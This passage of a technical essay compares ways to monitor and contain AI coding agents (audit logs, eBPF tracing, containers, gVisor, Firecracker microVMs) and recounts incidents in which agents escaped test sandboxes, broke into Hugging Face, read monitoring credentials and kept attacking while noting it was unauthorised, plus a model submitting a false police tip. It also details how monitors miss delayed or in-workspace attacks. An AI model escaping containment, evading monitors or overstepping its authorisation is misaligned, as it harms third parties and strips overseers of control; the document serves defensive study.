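Zhang suggests adding content checks in the environment where the agent works. A checker could read the file named in a mutate entry, hash it and compare the result with the hash the agent submitted. This would expose an edit the agent reported but never made. The checker has to read the file before it changes again and be out of the agent's reach. The checker would miss edits with no entry unless it also compared the whole directory with an earlier copy. Commands are harder to check. A matching output hash shows that the text exists, but confirming that the command produced it would mean running the command again, and many commands give different output each time.

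Tracing system calls comes closer to an independent record. On Linux, the audit framework auditd and tools based on eBPF can record every program that starts, every file it opens and every connection it makes, including those of an install hook. Zhang proposes checking agents' claims against such a trace but leaves this to future work, because it would first require matching system calls to reported actions. The trace also needs protection, because auditd writes plain text that a root user can edit unnoticed.

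*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares the steps an agent reports with a log of its tool calls and shell commands. Interceptors write the log to a directory that the agent can read but not change, and a script makes the comparison after the session. A logged call with no reported step suggests a hidden action, and a reported step with no logged call suggests a fabricated one. The script can also catch an agent that reports searching one cloud region when its tool call named another. But the shell interceptor records only which commands started, so if a program opens a key file on its own, the log would show the command that started the program but not the file access.

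*AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF to read the model's replies as they arrive, after decryption, and to monitor the system calls made by the agent's processes. It links replies to actions by tracing child processes back to the agent, looking for actions shortly after a reply, and finding file names, addresses or commands from the reply in later system calls. A second language model checks the combined record for signs of trouble.

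These links fail when an agent plants something that runs later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a compromised agent that adds an hourly scheduled task. An hour later, the system's scheduler runs the task, which opens a connection to the attacker. *AgentSight* cannot link that connection to the agent, because the scheduler is not a child process of the agent and the model's reply is long past.

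AgentLoupe attaches a label to each exchange with the model and passes it along inside the operating-system kernel. A process inherits its parent's label. Any file it writes gets the label, as does any process that later opens or runs that file. In the scheduled-task example, the label traced the outgoing connection back to the exchange that had created the script. In a second test, one session planted an instruction in a project file, a later session followed it, and the labels connected the two sessions.

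Those two cases are the only evidence on accuracy. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or fail to reach activity they should cover. Labels spreading too far is a familiar problem with such schemes, since one widely used file can pass its label to much of the system. The overhead seems acceptable. AgentLoupe added between 4.5% and 8% to completion time on three Claude Code tasks, each run five times.

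Bühler and colleagues avoid most of the matching problem with AgentSpy, which runs the agent in a microVM, records system calls and checks them against fixed rules, such as a ban on reading private keys or contacting servers outside an approved list. The rules apply regardless of which tool call was responsible. The researchers tested AgentSpy on five poisoned skills, with five runs each. The agent carried out the hidden instruction in 18 of the 25 runs, and AgentSpy detected 14 of those. It raised no alert in the seven runs where the agent didn't carry out the instruction, or in 25 control runs that had no hidden instruction.

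That is a good result for generic rules, although five scenarios with one harness is a small test. Monitoring made no statistically significant difference to running time in any of 12 comparisons, but ten runs on each side were enough to detect only a large slowdown. In one comparison, the median time was 141 seconds with monitoring and 107 without.

All four misses came from the same skill. Its script added an attacker's server to the project's Git settings as a place to send code. The change stayed inside the agent's permitted workspace and involved no network traffic, so it broke none of the rules. It would do harm only when someone later pushed code to that server. The trace contained the change, but recognising it as an attack would have taken a rule written by someone who knew that the task did not require adding a server.

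## How do Docker containers and Firecracker microVMs contain what an agent runs?

A system-call trace can show that an install hook opened the credentials file, but keeping the file out of the hook's reach takes a sandbox. Zhang mentions two ways to build one, Docker containers and Firecracker microVMs. A container is a group of processes that have a restricted view of the machine but still share its operating-system kernel. A microVM is a virtual machine with its own kernel. Either can hide the credentials file if whoever sets up the sandbox leaves the file out. They differ mainly in how much has to go wrong before code inside can reach the rest of the machine.

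### The installer in a Docker container

A container starts from an image, a packaged file system with the programs and libraries it needs. Suppose the developer starts a container from an image that includes the package installer, shares the project directory with the container and has the agent run its commands inside it. On Linux, the installer and its hook are then ordinary processes on the developer's machine. The operating-system kernel runs them directly, alongside the developer's editor and browser, but applies extra rules to them.

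Most of the separation comes from namespaces, which give a group of processes their own version of something they would normally share with other processes. Infosec Institute's *How Docker primitives secure container environments* lists six kinds, covering process numbers, users, host names, communication between processes, mount points and network interfaces. Mount points matter most for the installer because they determine which directories it can access. The container has only the directories in its image and any that the developer adds, such as the project. The credentials file is on the same physical disk, but no path inside the container leads to it.

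Control groups limit how much processor time, memory and disk traffic a container can use. If the hook tried to mine cryptocurrency, a control group could stop it from using all of the machine's processor time. According to Docker's security documentation, control groups don't prevent one container from accessing another's data.

Linux also divides root's powers into separate permissions called capabilities. Docker grants a container only a short list of them, so a hook running as root in the container cannot load new code into the operating-system kernel or mount another disk. The limit matters because root inside a container is, by default, the same user as root outside. Docker can map it to an ordinary user instead, but the operator has to turn this on.

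The last layer is seccomp, a filter on the system calls a process may make. An older guide from Red Hat says that Docker's default filter blocks 44 of more than 300 calls, and *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) confirms the figure for a version of Docker current in May 2026. In *Firecracker*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) regard seccomp as the most important security boundary in a container, but explain that strict filters are hard to use because programs' needs vary widely. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different calls, while a typical Ubuntu installation needed 224. Choosing a filter for an agent is even harder, since nobody knows in advance which programs it will install.

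When the hook tries to open the credentials file, seccomp allows the call because nearly every program opens files. The operating-system kernel looks for the path among the container's own directories, finds nothing and returns an error. If the hook then tries to connect to the attacker's server, it will probably succeed, because Docker containers can open outgoing connections unless someone restricts them. It can then send the project's source code, but not the credentials.

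### The shared operating-system kernel

All of these checks are part of the operating-system kernel they protect. If one of the hundreds of permitted system calls has a serious bug, code in the container may be able to take control of the kernel, and with it every file and every other container on the machine. Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, observe that container escapes usually include an attack on the kernel. They work for Edera, which sells an alternative, but this part of their argument is widely accepted. Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, likewise considers an ordinary container too weak for agent-generated code.

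A program inside a container can easily see details of the host it shares. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran Daytona, an agent sandbox product that used ordinary containers, on a rented server, a program in the container could read the host's exact kernel version, processor model and disk serial numbers. Reading these details is not an escape, but the kernel version helps an attacker work out which known bugs might apply.

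### Settings that undo the protection

Privileged mode removes most of these restrictions. It gives a container root's full set of capabilities and turns off the default seccomp filter. Operators use it for software that has to manage hardware or run Docker itself, and a coding agent may well need Docker to build or test a project. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Daytona always started its containers in privileged mode. They checked seven extra protections and found that an operator could not turn on five of them without editing Daytona's source code, in four cases because of privileged mode.

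Mounting the Docker socket in the agent's container is just as risky, though it looks safer. The socket is a special file through which the Docker daemon, the background program that creates containers, receives commands. An operator might mount it so that the agent can build images. But the daemon runs as root by default and can give a new container access to any host directory, including the entire file system, so anything that can use the socket effectively controls the host. Docker therefore advises operators to let only trusted users control the daemon, which rules out an agent that runs unknown packages.

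A developer might mount their home directory in the container so that the agent has their usual settings and login details. The hook then finds the credentials file in its usual place and reads it, even though all of the container's mechanisms are working. The same would happen in a microVM with that directory inside.

### Operating-system sandboxes for local agents

Preparing an image is inconvenient for someone whose compilers, tools and settings are already on a laptop. Operating systems offer ways to restrict an ordinary process without one. Landlock, a Linux feature, lets a program give up access to files and network ports, for itself and for every process it starts afterwards. On macOS, Seatbelt restricts a process according to a written profile of what it may do. Bubblewrap, a small Linux tool, starts a program in its own namespaces, much like a container without an image.

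Anthropic's sandbox-runtime uses operating-system sandboxing for local agents and sends their network traffic through a proxy that filters by domain, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026). *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) places the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build in a broader group that relies on either the operating system or a language runtime.

In the installer example, the harness sets the restrictions before it starts the shell. The installer inherits them from the shell, and the hook from the installer, as Lampson's transitivity rule requires. When the hook tries to open the credentials file, it gets a permission error.

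That only works if the policy covers the file. A container starts almost empty and the operator adds to it, but here the developer's real home directory is still in place. If the policy allows reads by default and blocks a list of known secrets, a credentials file in an unusual location remains readable.

These sandboxes add very little delay. *Sandlock* (2026) presents a tool that combines Landlock with seccomp and needs no administrator rights. In its developers' tests, it added a median of about 5 milliseconds to a program's start time over 20 runs, and Docker was roughly 44 times slower. It also passed all ten of their checks of whether it enforced its policy, though ten is a small number for a security tool.

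The sandbox still shares the host's operating-system kernel, so a bug in the kernel can defeat the sandbox. Prasakis accepts that containers are weaker than microVMs but leaves open whether Seatbelt is also weaker in practice, since the answer depends on which attacks one is worried about.

### gVisor

gVisor, from Google, puts a second program between the container and the host's operating-system kernel. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes its two parts. Sentry acts as an operating-system kernel for the container and answers most system calls itself. Gofer passes requests for files to the host. Both are ordinary programs, running in what is known as user space, outside the host's operating-system kernel.

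When the hook tries to open the credentials file, Sentry receives the call, and the hook gets an error if the operator did not supply that file. If the hook instead makes an obscure system call to try to reach a bug, Sentry may handle the call in its own code or refuse it. Sentry must make its own system calls to the host, but a seccomp filter limits which ones. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test, the filter permitted 84.

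Sentry has to reproduce the behaviour of Linux, so some programs may not work or may run slowly, but compatibility now seems good enough for most agents. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, an article on gVisor's own blog, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents in gVisor, along with Chrome, a chat server and language models on GPUs. They also ran Docker inside gVisor with full capabilities. Those capabilities apply only to Sentry's version of Linux, so root in the sandbox has no special power over the host.

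gVisor costs most in programs that make many system calls, Narasimha notes. Installing packages is probably one of the worse cases, because an installer may create thousands of small files, while a long calculation would lose much less.

### Firecracker

Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor, a program that creates a virtual machine and imitates the hardware it needs. Amazon Web Services developed it for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs on shared servers, and released it as open source in December 2018. Lambda had previously put each customer in a separate virtual machine and used containers to separate that customer's programs from one another. Amazon wanted to give every program the stronger boundary of a virtual machine without the usual overhead.

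The processor enforces a microVM's boundary, using virtualisation features that let it run a guest's code directly while keeping that code within the guest's own memory. Firecracker uses KVM, the part of Linux that controls these features, to start a guest with its own Linux kernel. Each microVM has a separate Firecracker process on the host. When the guest needs something outside its memory, such as its disk, the processor pauses the guest's code and hands control to KVM and Firecracker.

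Suppose the agent runs the installer in a microVM whose virtual disk contains a copy of the project. The hook's request for the credentials file goes to the guest's kernel, which doesn't find the file on the virtual disk and returns an error. The host's kernel never receives a request to open that file. If the hook opens a file that is on the virtual disk, the guest's kernel works out which numbered blocks contain it, and Firecracker reads those blocks from a disk image on the host.

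Agache and colleagues chose virtual disks over shared directories for security, because file-system code is large and complex. Somebody therefore has to copy the agent's project into the microVM and the results out, or arrange another way to share them.

If the hook exploits a bug in the guest's kernel, it controls only the guest. To reach the host, it must also exploit a flaw in Firecracker, KVM or the processor. The designers kept Firecracker small to make such flaws less likely. The 2020 version imitated a network card, disks, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. QEMU, a general-purpose alternative, imitated more than 40 devices and had over 1.4 million lines of code, compared with about 50,000 for Firecracker. Firecracker's developers have since added devices, which LinuxLinks says include a source of random numbers, persistent memory and a way to add memory to a running guest.

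Firecracker also has a jailer, which guards against bugs in Firecracker itself. Before the guest starts, the jailer puts the Firecracker process into a restricted environment with few files, separate namespaces, reduced privileges and a seccomp filter. Docker uses the same Linux features, but Firecracker's filter can be much stricter because Firecracker is one known program. In 2020 the filter allowed 24 system calls, with further limits on their arguments. The version in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test allowed 55.

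An agent in a microVM needs a way to receive tasks and return results. It can use a virtual network card or vsock, a direct channel between guest and host that doesn't need an ordinary network. *Tracekit Box* chose Firecracker partly for vsock, because the host can give a guest a few specific channels without a general network connection.

A microVM still has Linux in its trusted computing base, because KVM is part of the host kernel and Firecracker relies on that kernel for disk access, networking and memory. Moore and Zenla consider this a drawback. Agache and colleagues accept that it makes the trusted computing base larger, but point out that a virtual machine monitor mostly uses common, well-tested parts of Linux. They cite earlier research in which only 3% of kernel bugs were in frequently used code. This is a good reason to expect fewer escapes, though it doesn't rule them out.

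Virtual machines on one server can also leak information through the processor hardware they share, a modern form of Lampson's covert channels. Amazon therefore runs its Firecracker servers without hyper-threading, a feature that lets two programs share a processor core. A company that runs strangers' agents side by side needs such precautions more than a developer with one microVM on a laptop.

### Boot times, snapshots and memory

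According to the best-known figures, from the 2020 paper, a Firecracker microVM boots in less than 125 milliseconds and uses less than 5 MB of extra memory, and one host can start up to 150 microVMs a second. Firecracker's developers still commit to the boot time and memory limits for guests with a specially tuned kernel, and they test both limits automatically.

For their boot tests, Agache and colleagues used a server with 48 processor cores and 384 GB of memory, and guests with one virtual processor, 256 MB of memory and no network. They stopped timing when the guest started its first process. Adding a network card increased the boot time by about 20 milliseconds, and replacing the tuned kernel with Ubuntu's standard one added another 900. An agent also has to wait for its tools and libraries to load, so 125 milliseconds is a poor estimate of how soon the installer can run.

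Even 125 milliseconds was too slow for Lambda at busy times, so Amazon keeps some microVMs ready in advance. The average number it needs is the rate of new requests multiplied by the time it takes to create each microVM. At eight requests a second, that is 8 × 0.125 = 1 spare microVM. If creation took two seconds, Amazon would need 16 for the same traffic.

A host can also start microVMs faster by saving a snapshot of the memory and device state of one that has already booted, then loading it whenever it needs another. According to *Aquifer* (2026), microVM services depend on snapshots because every microVM needs its own virtual processors, disks and network cards, whereas an operating system can start a new process with little work by copying an existing one. Snapshots need care because any credential in memory when the host saves a snapshot will be in every microVM started from it.

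In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much time preparation can save. They used containers, but downloading and loading libraries takes time in a microVM too. A container whose image was not yet on the machine took 17.4 seconds to become ready with three large Python libraries, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer that contained them. With a snapshot already on the machine, a sandbox with one of the three libraries loaded was ready in 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. Restore time was roughly 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte, or about 0.63 seconds for a 100 MB snapshot.

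It is hard to know what to put in the snapshot. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues studied, the agent imported new packages after its first turn. The missing library in the installer example is such a package, and downloading it may well take longer than starting any of these sandboxes.

For companies that run many agents, memory is often the bigger problem. In the 2020 tests, Firecracker itself used about 3 MB per microVM and QEMU about 131 MB, but these figures exclude the memory assigned to the guest. An agent's microVM keeps much of that memory while the agent waits for a model to reply. *TenonAgent* (2026) tested Firecracker on hosts limited to 8, 12 and 16 GB. A simple baseline called Eager completed 20% to 70% of attempts because microVMs competed for memory and ran out. TenonAgent avoided these failures by reclaiming memory from waiting microVMs and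 giving it to those with work to do.

### Kata Containers and Docker Sandboxes

Kata Containers runs a container, or a small group of related ones, inside a lightweight virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel, and operators can keep using their container tools. On Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many servers, the operator selects Kata or gVisor with a setting called RuntimeClass. With Kata, the installer runs in an ordinary container inside a virtual machine. Kata can use virtual machine monitors other than Firecracker, and in 2020 it usually used QEMU.

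Hosted agent services use both containers and microVMs. *Tide* (2026) describes platforms that give each agent its own microVM, with Firecracker and Kata as examples. The harness runs inside the microVM with the project and the tools. The microVM protects other customers and the host from the agent's commands, but it does not protect the harness, because the commands run in the same microVM.

Agents can share an operating-system kernel even when their containers run inside virtual machines. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes DeepSeek's system for training agents, which puts containers inside larger worker virtual machines and supports millions of sandboxes at once. Containers in the same worker share its kernel. DeepSeek gives each sandbox network rules and an AppArmor profile, which lists what a program may access. This arrangement makes sense when all the agents belong to one company,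 but it would be riskier with agents from competing customers.

Docker Sandboxes runs microVMs on developers' own computers. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) explains that the product uses Docker's own virtual machine monitor and the virtualisation system built into macOS, Windows or Linux. Firecracker could not have supported all three operating systems because it needs a Linux host.

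Each of these sandboxes has its own Docker Engine, with a daemon and containers separate from the host's. The agent can build images and act as root without access to the host's Docker socket or privileged mode on the host. If the installer's hook takes over everything inside, the developer can delete the sandbox. But the project directory is shared with the host, so changes there remain after the sandbox is deleted.

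Docker's article reports that building a 354-page website took 104.6 seconds on the host and 88.6 seconds in the sandbox, a difference it attributes to normal variation between runs. One build cannot establish that the sandbox adds no overhead, but it suggests that any delay is tolerable for this sort of work. The build also ran into a compatibility problem on an Apple computer because one library assumed a different size for blocks of memory. Finding the cause took half an hour.

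### How the sandboxes compare

Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested five products on the same server with default settings. They ran a trivial command and then a Python program that loaded two large libraries, each 100 times, and counted the different system calls that reached the host's operating-system kernel. They also checked whether a program inside each product could read 28 details of the host.

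| Product and technology | Different host calls, light and heavy test | Seccomp filter on the host process | Host details visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona, ordinary container | 57 and 62 | None | 10 |
| gVisor | 33 and 41 | 84 calls permitted | 2 |
| E2B, Firecracker | 13 and 13 | 55 calls permitted | 0 |
| microsandbox, a microVM using libkrun | 22 and 25 | None | 0 |
| Arrakis, a microVM using Cloud Hypervisor | 5 and 8 | On 32 of 33 threads | 1 |

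The container used the most host calls because the host's kernel served its programs directly. The number for Firecracker stayed at 13 because the guest's kernel handled the extra work. A low count means an attacker has fewer places to look for a bug, but it doesn't measure how many bugs are there.

The microVM products also differed considerably. Arrakis made the host-style virtualisation device available to ordinary programs in its guests by default, which gives attackers more to exploit. E2B had the strictest seccomp filter, but the version of Firecracker in its default self-hosted setup had not changed for 399 days. An operator who chooses a microVM for security still has to check the settings and install updates.

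Speed is harder to compare, because small choices in a test can change the result. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) lists disk caching, network setup and processor core assignment among the things a fair test must keep equal. Containers usually run calculations at close to full speed, but in *Sandlock*'s test of the Redis database, Docker reached about 76% of the throughput of an unsandboxed program. The test sent 100,000 small requests from 50 clients, so it mostly measured networking.

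Input and output were also Firecracker's weak point in 2020. A guest completed about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, and its network traffic reached about 15 gigabits a second, compared with 44 for the host. Agache and colleagues expected to improve both, so these figures are poor guides to current performance.

The following table combines results from different machines and tests, so the figures show rough size and do not support a ranking.

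| Sandbox | Shared with the host | Must be trusted | Start time | Extra memory | Slowdown | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Operating-system kernel and permitted files | That kernel and the policy | About 5 ms extra for Sandlock | No second kernel | Very small delay in Sandlock's Redis test | A supported operating system |
| Docker container | Operating-system kernel and mounted directories | That kernel and the Docker daemon | 0.38 s in Moore and Zenla's test | No second kernel | Small for calculations, 24% lower Redis throughput in Sandlock's test | Linux, or a Linux virtual machine on a Mac |
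| gVisor | Part of the operating-system kernel, through Sentry, and supplied files | Sentry, Gofer and the host's kernel | No virtual machine has to boot | One Sentry per sandbox | Highest with many system calls | Linux |
| Firecracker | Hardware, KVM and chosen channels | Firecracker, the host's kernel and the processor | Up to 125 ms to the first process in a tuned guest | About 3 MB plus the guest's memory | Small for calculations, larger for disk and network in 2020 | Linux with hardware virtualisation |
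| Kata Containers | Hardware and chosen files or channels | The virtual machine monitor, the host's kernel and the processor | A guest kernel has to boot | The monitor plus the guest's memory | Depends on the monitor and drivers | Hardware virtualisation in the usual setup |
| Docker Sandboxes | Hardware and the project directory | Docker's monitor and proxy, the host system and the processor | Seconds | A guest kernel, a Docker Engine and separate images | None visible in one build | macOS, Windows or Linux with virtualisation |

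The differences in speed rarely matter much to a single developer. According to *Sandlock*, a call to a model takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, so an extra fraction of a second at the start of a session is barely noticeable. The delay matters more to a service that creates a new sandbox for every short command.

Hardware can be a more serious obstacle. Most rented cloud servers are already virtual machines, and Firecracker runs in them only if the provider allows one virtual machine to run inside another. Otherwise the operator has to rent a whole physical server. Moore and Zenla put the price at more than $4 an hour on Amazon's cloud, compared with less than one cent for the smallest virtual server. A large service can spread that cost over hundreds or thousands of microVMs, but someone who needs just one has to pay all of it.

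### What a sandbox lets through

Agents sometimes escape from sandboxes. Prasakis cites an OpenAI system that got out of one and broke into the company Hugging Face. But an attacker may not need to escape, because a useful sandbox has openings that its operator made on purpose.

Permitted network destinations are one such opening. A coding agent usually needs github.com to download code, but users can also publish files there. Docker Sandboxes checks the domain of a request but not its contents, so, as Docker acknowledges, an agent could send data out through a permitted site. Even if a list of approved domains stops the installer's hook from contacting an unknown server, the hook might still be able to post the project's source code on an approved site.

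Even in a microVM, credentials inside the sandbox are available to whatever runs there, including the hook. Some products keep credentials outside the sandbox and add them to approved requests. The hook then can't copy them, but it may still be able to make requests that use them.

The agent also has to hand back its work, and some project files run automatically. These include package scripts, build settings and Git hooks, which are small programs that Git starts when a developer saves or sends changes. If the installer's hook alters one of these files, the altered file may later run under the developer's own account, outside the sandbox. Git hooks do not appear in Git's usual list of changes, so a developer who checks only that list before accepting the agent's work will miss an altered hook.

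## When is a record enough, and when must an action be stopped first?

If an altered Git hook leaves a sandbox with the agent's work, the developer can use a record of changed files to find it and restore the original. That is enough if the hook has not run yet, or if it did something easy to reverse. If the hook has already sent a key to a stranger, the developer can only use the record to identify which key to replace.

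### The case for relying on records

Lampson argued in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004) that security outside computing depends more on accountability than on locks. A determined burglar can get past most front doors, but burglary is fairly rare because burglars risk being caught and punished. Locks therefore don't have to stop every burglar, and better ones cost more and inconvenience residents.

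Weitzner, Abelson, Berners-Lee and colleagues applied a similar argument to personal data in *Information Accountability* (2008). Access controls can't protect information once it has got out, and people can often infer a private fact from public ones. They proposed instead to track how people use data, so that others can check each use against the rules and hold someone responsible for misuse. One of their models was US credit-reporting law, which lets agencies collect a great deal about a person but restricts what others may use it for.

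The argument is somewhat persuasive for agents, because limits on them interfere with useful work. An agent with no network connection cannot download a library it needs, whereas a log such as PunkGo's barely slows it down.

### What accountability requires

Accountability depends on three conditions that are each doubtful for an AI agent: someone reads the record in time, the harm can be reversed, and some party can be deterred by the threat of punishment or can pay for the damage.

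Reading an agent's log is already a problem on a personal computer. A personal agent could take 1,000 actions in a day, and at ten seconds an entry, a person would need two hours and 47 minutes to read the log. Software can do most of this reading, but then people have to trust the software. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* describes how researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents. In six days they had to review more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the break-in. They don't believe this agent deceived them, but they can't confirm that.

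Whether someone can undo the harm depends on the action. Restoring a file from version control takes a minute. Revoking a leaked key prevents further use but does not bring back data that someone has already copied. A log of hashes like PunkGo's is not enough to restore a file, which also requires a copy that the agent cannot reach.

Deterrence is the weakest of the three. An agent has no money to pay damages. The nearest thing to punishment is penalising bad behaviour in training, which changes later versions of the model but not the run in progress. Agents can also be wrong about what earns them a reward. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents kept attacking another company days after they had the answers to their test, because they believed the grader also checked how they had found the answers. The grader did not check this, so the extra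 attacks gained them nothing. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others refused to take part.

People and companies can be deterred. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident, and that other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. Someone who publishes a malicious package is harder to reach, since an attack over the internet can come from anywhere. The pressure therefore falls mainly on the companies that build and run agents. Their most obvious response is to contain their agents better, so holding companies accountable gives them a reason to build sandboxes but is a poor substitute for having them.

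### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Stopping an action before it happens requires a mechanism that can detect it in advance. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out what such a mechanism can achieve in principle. He considered a monitor that checks a program's steps one at a time and halts the program when the next step would break the policy. The monitor can use what the program has done so far, but it cannot predict what the program will do later or compare this run with other possible runs.

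Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are policies requiring that some bad thing never happens. A policy is a safety property if every run that violates it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does afterward can make up for the violation.

| Policy for the package installer | Can a monitor enforce it by halting the program? | Reason |
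|---|---|---|
| Never open the credentials file | Yes | The request to open the file would be the violation |
| Make no outside connection after opening the credentials file | Yes | The monitor can remember that the program opened the file |
| Eventually restore any settings it changed | No | At every moment the program might still do so, and halting it would prevent that |
| Reveal nothing about the key in its output | No | The answer depends on what the output would have been with a different key |

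An operator who cares about the last policy can instead enforce a stricter one, such as the ban on connections after the file has been opened. This ban also blocks harmless connections, including a test against a real cloud service that needs the key.

A monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property and the monitor can detect and stop every relevant step before it takes effect. PunkGo does not meet the second condition for any command, and a harness does not meet it for the steps of an install hook.

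Records can help enforce some policies that halting cannot, because an investigator can compare many agent runs afterwards. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a review of past training runs for the model mainly responsible. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply during training. A monitor that checked one agent run at a time could not have found that trend.

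### A simple model of the loss

The choice between recording and stopping can be written as a sum:

L = r × h × T + U

L is the expected loss per month, r is the number of harmful actions per month, h is the harm each one does per hour until someone stops it, and T is the number of hours until then. U is the expected irreversible harm per month. If each harmful action does irreversible harm u, then U = r × u.

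The numbers below are invented. The file edit puts a wrong setting into a project under version control. The leaked key gives a stranger access to a customer database, which the stranger copies within minutes.

| | Wrong file edit | Leaked key |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per month (r) | 2 | 0.05, or one every 20 months |
| Harm per hour (h) | $5 | $200 |
| Hours until someone stops it (T) | 24 | 24 |
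| Irreversible harm per action (u) | $0 | $40,000 |
| **Expected monthly loss** | 2 × 5 × 24 = **$240** | 0.05 × 200 × 24 + 0.05 × 40,000 = **$2,240** |
| Loss if someone responds in 2 hours | $20 | $2,020 |
| Loss if a sandbox prevents nine in ten | $24 | $224 |

A faster response saves $220 a month in both cases. For the file edit, that saving is nearly the whole loss, so a log that someone reads promptly does about as well as the sandbox. For the leaked key, it is a tenth of the loss, and even an instant response after the copying would leave a loss of $2,000. A record is enough when the irreversible part of the loss is small and someone responds to the record. When the irreversible part is large, the action is worth stopping first, even if it is rare.

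The model treats r and h as constants, which is probably too optimistic. An intruder can use each hour to access more systems, so h may rise with time. If agents pass on what they learn, r rises too. Copies of one AI model also tend to share faults, so harmful actions may come in clusters.

Developers can sometimes reduce r without a sandbox or a log. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions of OpenAI's public products. This was one evaluation, and the reduction would not apply to a malicious install hook, which runs without any input from the model.

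T also has several parts. Something has to raise an alert, someone has to understand it, and someone with the authority to stop the agent has to decide to do so.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet. The boundaries failed, and the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of answers to the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of it. OpenAI's own accounts give these dates:

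| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and some forbidden internet access | No effective action |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test run | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and revoked credentials, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
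| 8 July | Agents regained internet access | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led staff to the connection with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

Recording and alerting largely worked here. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and responders already knew which test was behind the activity. Most of the delay came from understanding what they had found and deciding to stop it. T was 23 days from that alert to the shutdown. Stopping the run on 27 June would have given staff time to find out why agents were getting out, but it might not have prevented the break-in, since agents got out again a day after the tests resumed in July.

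The harm grew during the delay. Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied some private data into a public dataset. Hugging Face could replace credentials and rebuild servers, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of the data. The records themselves were also at risk because, according to Axios, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

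On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a microVM sandbox instead of containers, and at first it blocked all their outbound network access. It also changed how staff respond to alerts. In June, they had needed a reason to stop the run. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Given the dates, this seems to me the right kind of change.

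OpenAI also reports that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which did not cover these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That test favours the system, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. An earlier alert also helps only if staff act on it, and the break-in happened even though the June alert had given them two weeks' warning.

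### Anthropic and the false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic noticed about two months later, according to Loupia's *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (2026). It told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was submitted. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

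Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers several kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. That is fair for the police tip, but only because the site treated it as spam. If a detective had spent a day investigating it, a log could not have recovered that time. Anthropic also could not withdraw the tip on its own, because it was in someone else's database. When an agent acts on another organisation's systems, undoing the harm usually starts with telling that organisation, which is one reason to require incident reporting.

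*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. In the model, T had been about two months, and Anthropic chose to bring r close to zero instead of relying on a faster response. It therefore cannot use live websites to test the behaviour that customers will see there. Under OpenAI's less drastic plan, high-risk workloads have no direct internet access but can use a cached service when a specific task requires it. An agent could then read a saved copy of a page but could not send a form to the site's owner.

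### When containment fails

Sandboxes fail too, and improving them may not be enough to contain more capable agents. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the OpenAI incident, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". Agents will be much more capable in six months, and if they have the same motives, they will look for new holes. The cryptographer Green (2026) notes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September after catching an agent that had reached an outside chatbot. The company had been tightening its controls for two months by then.

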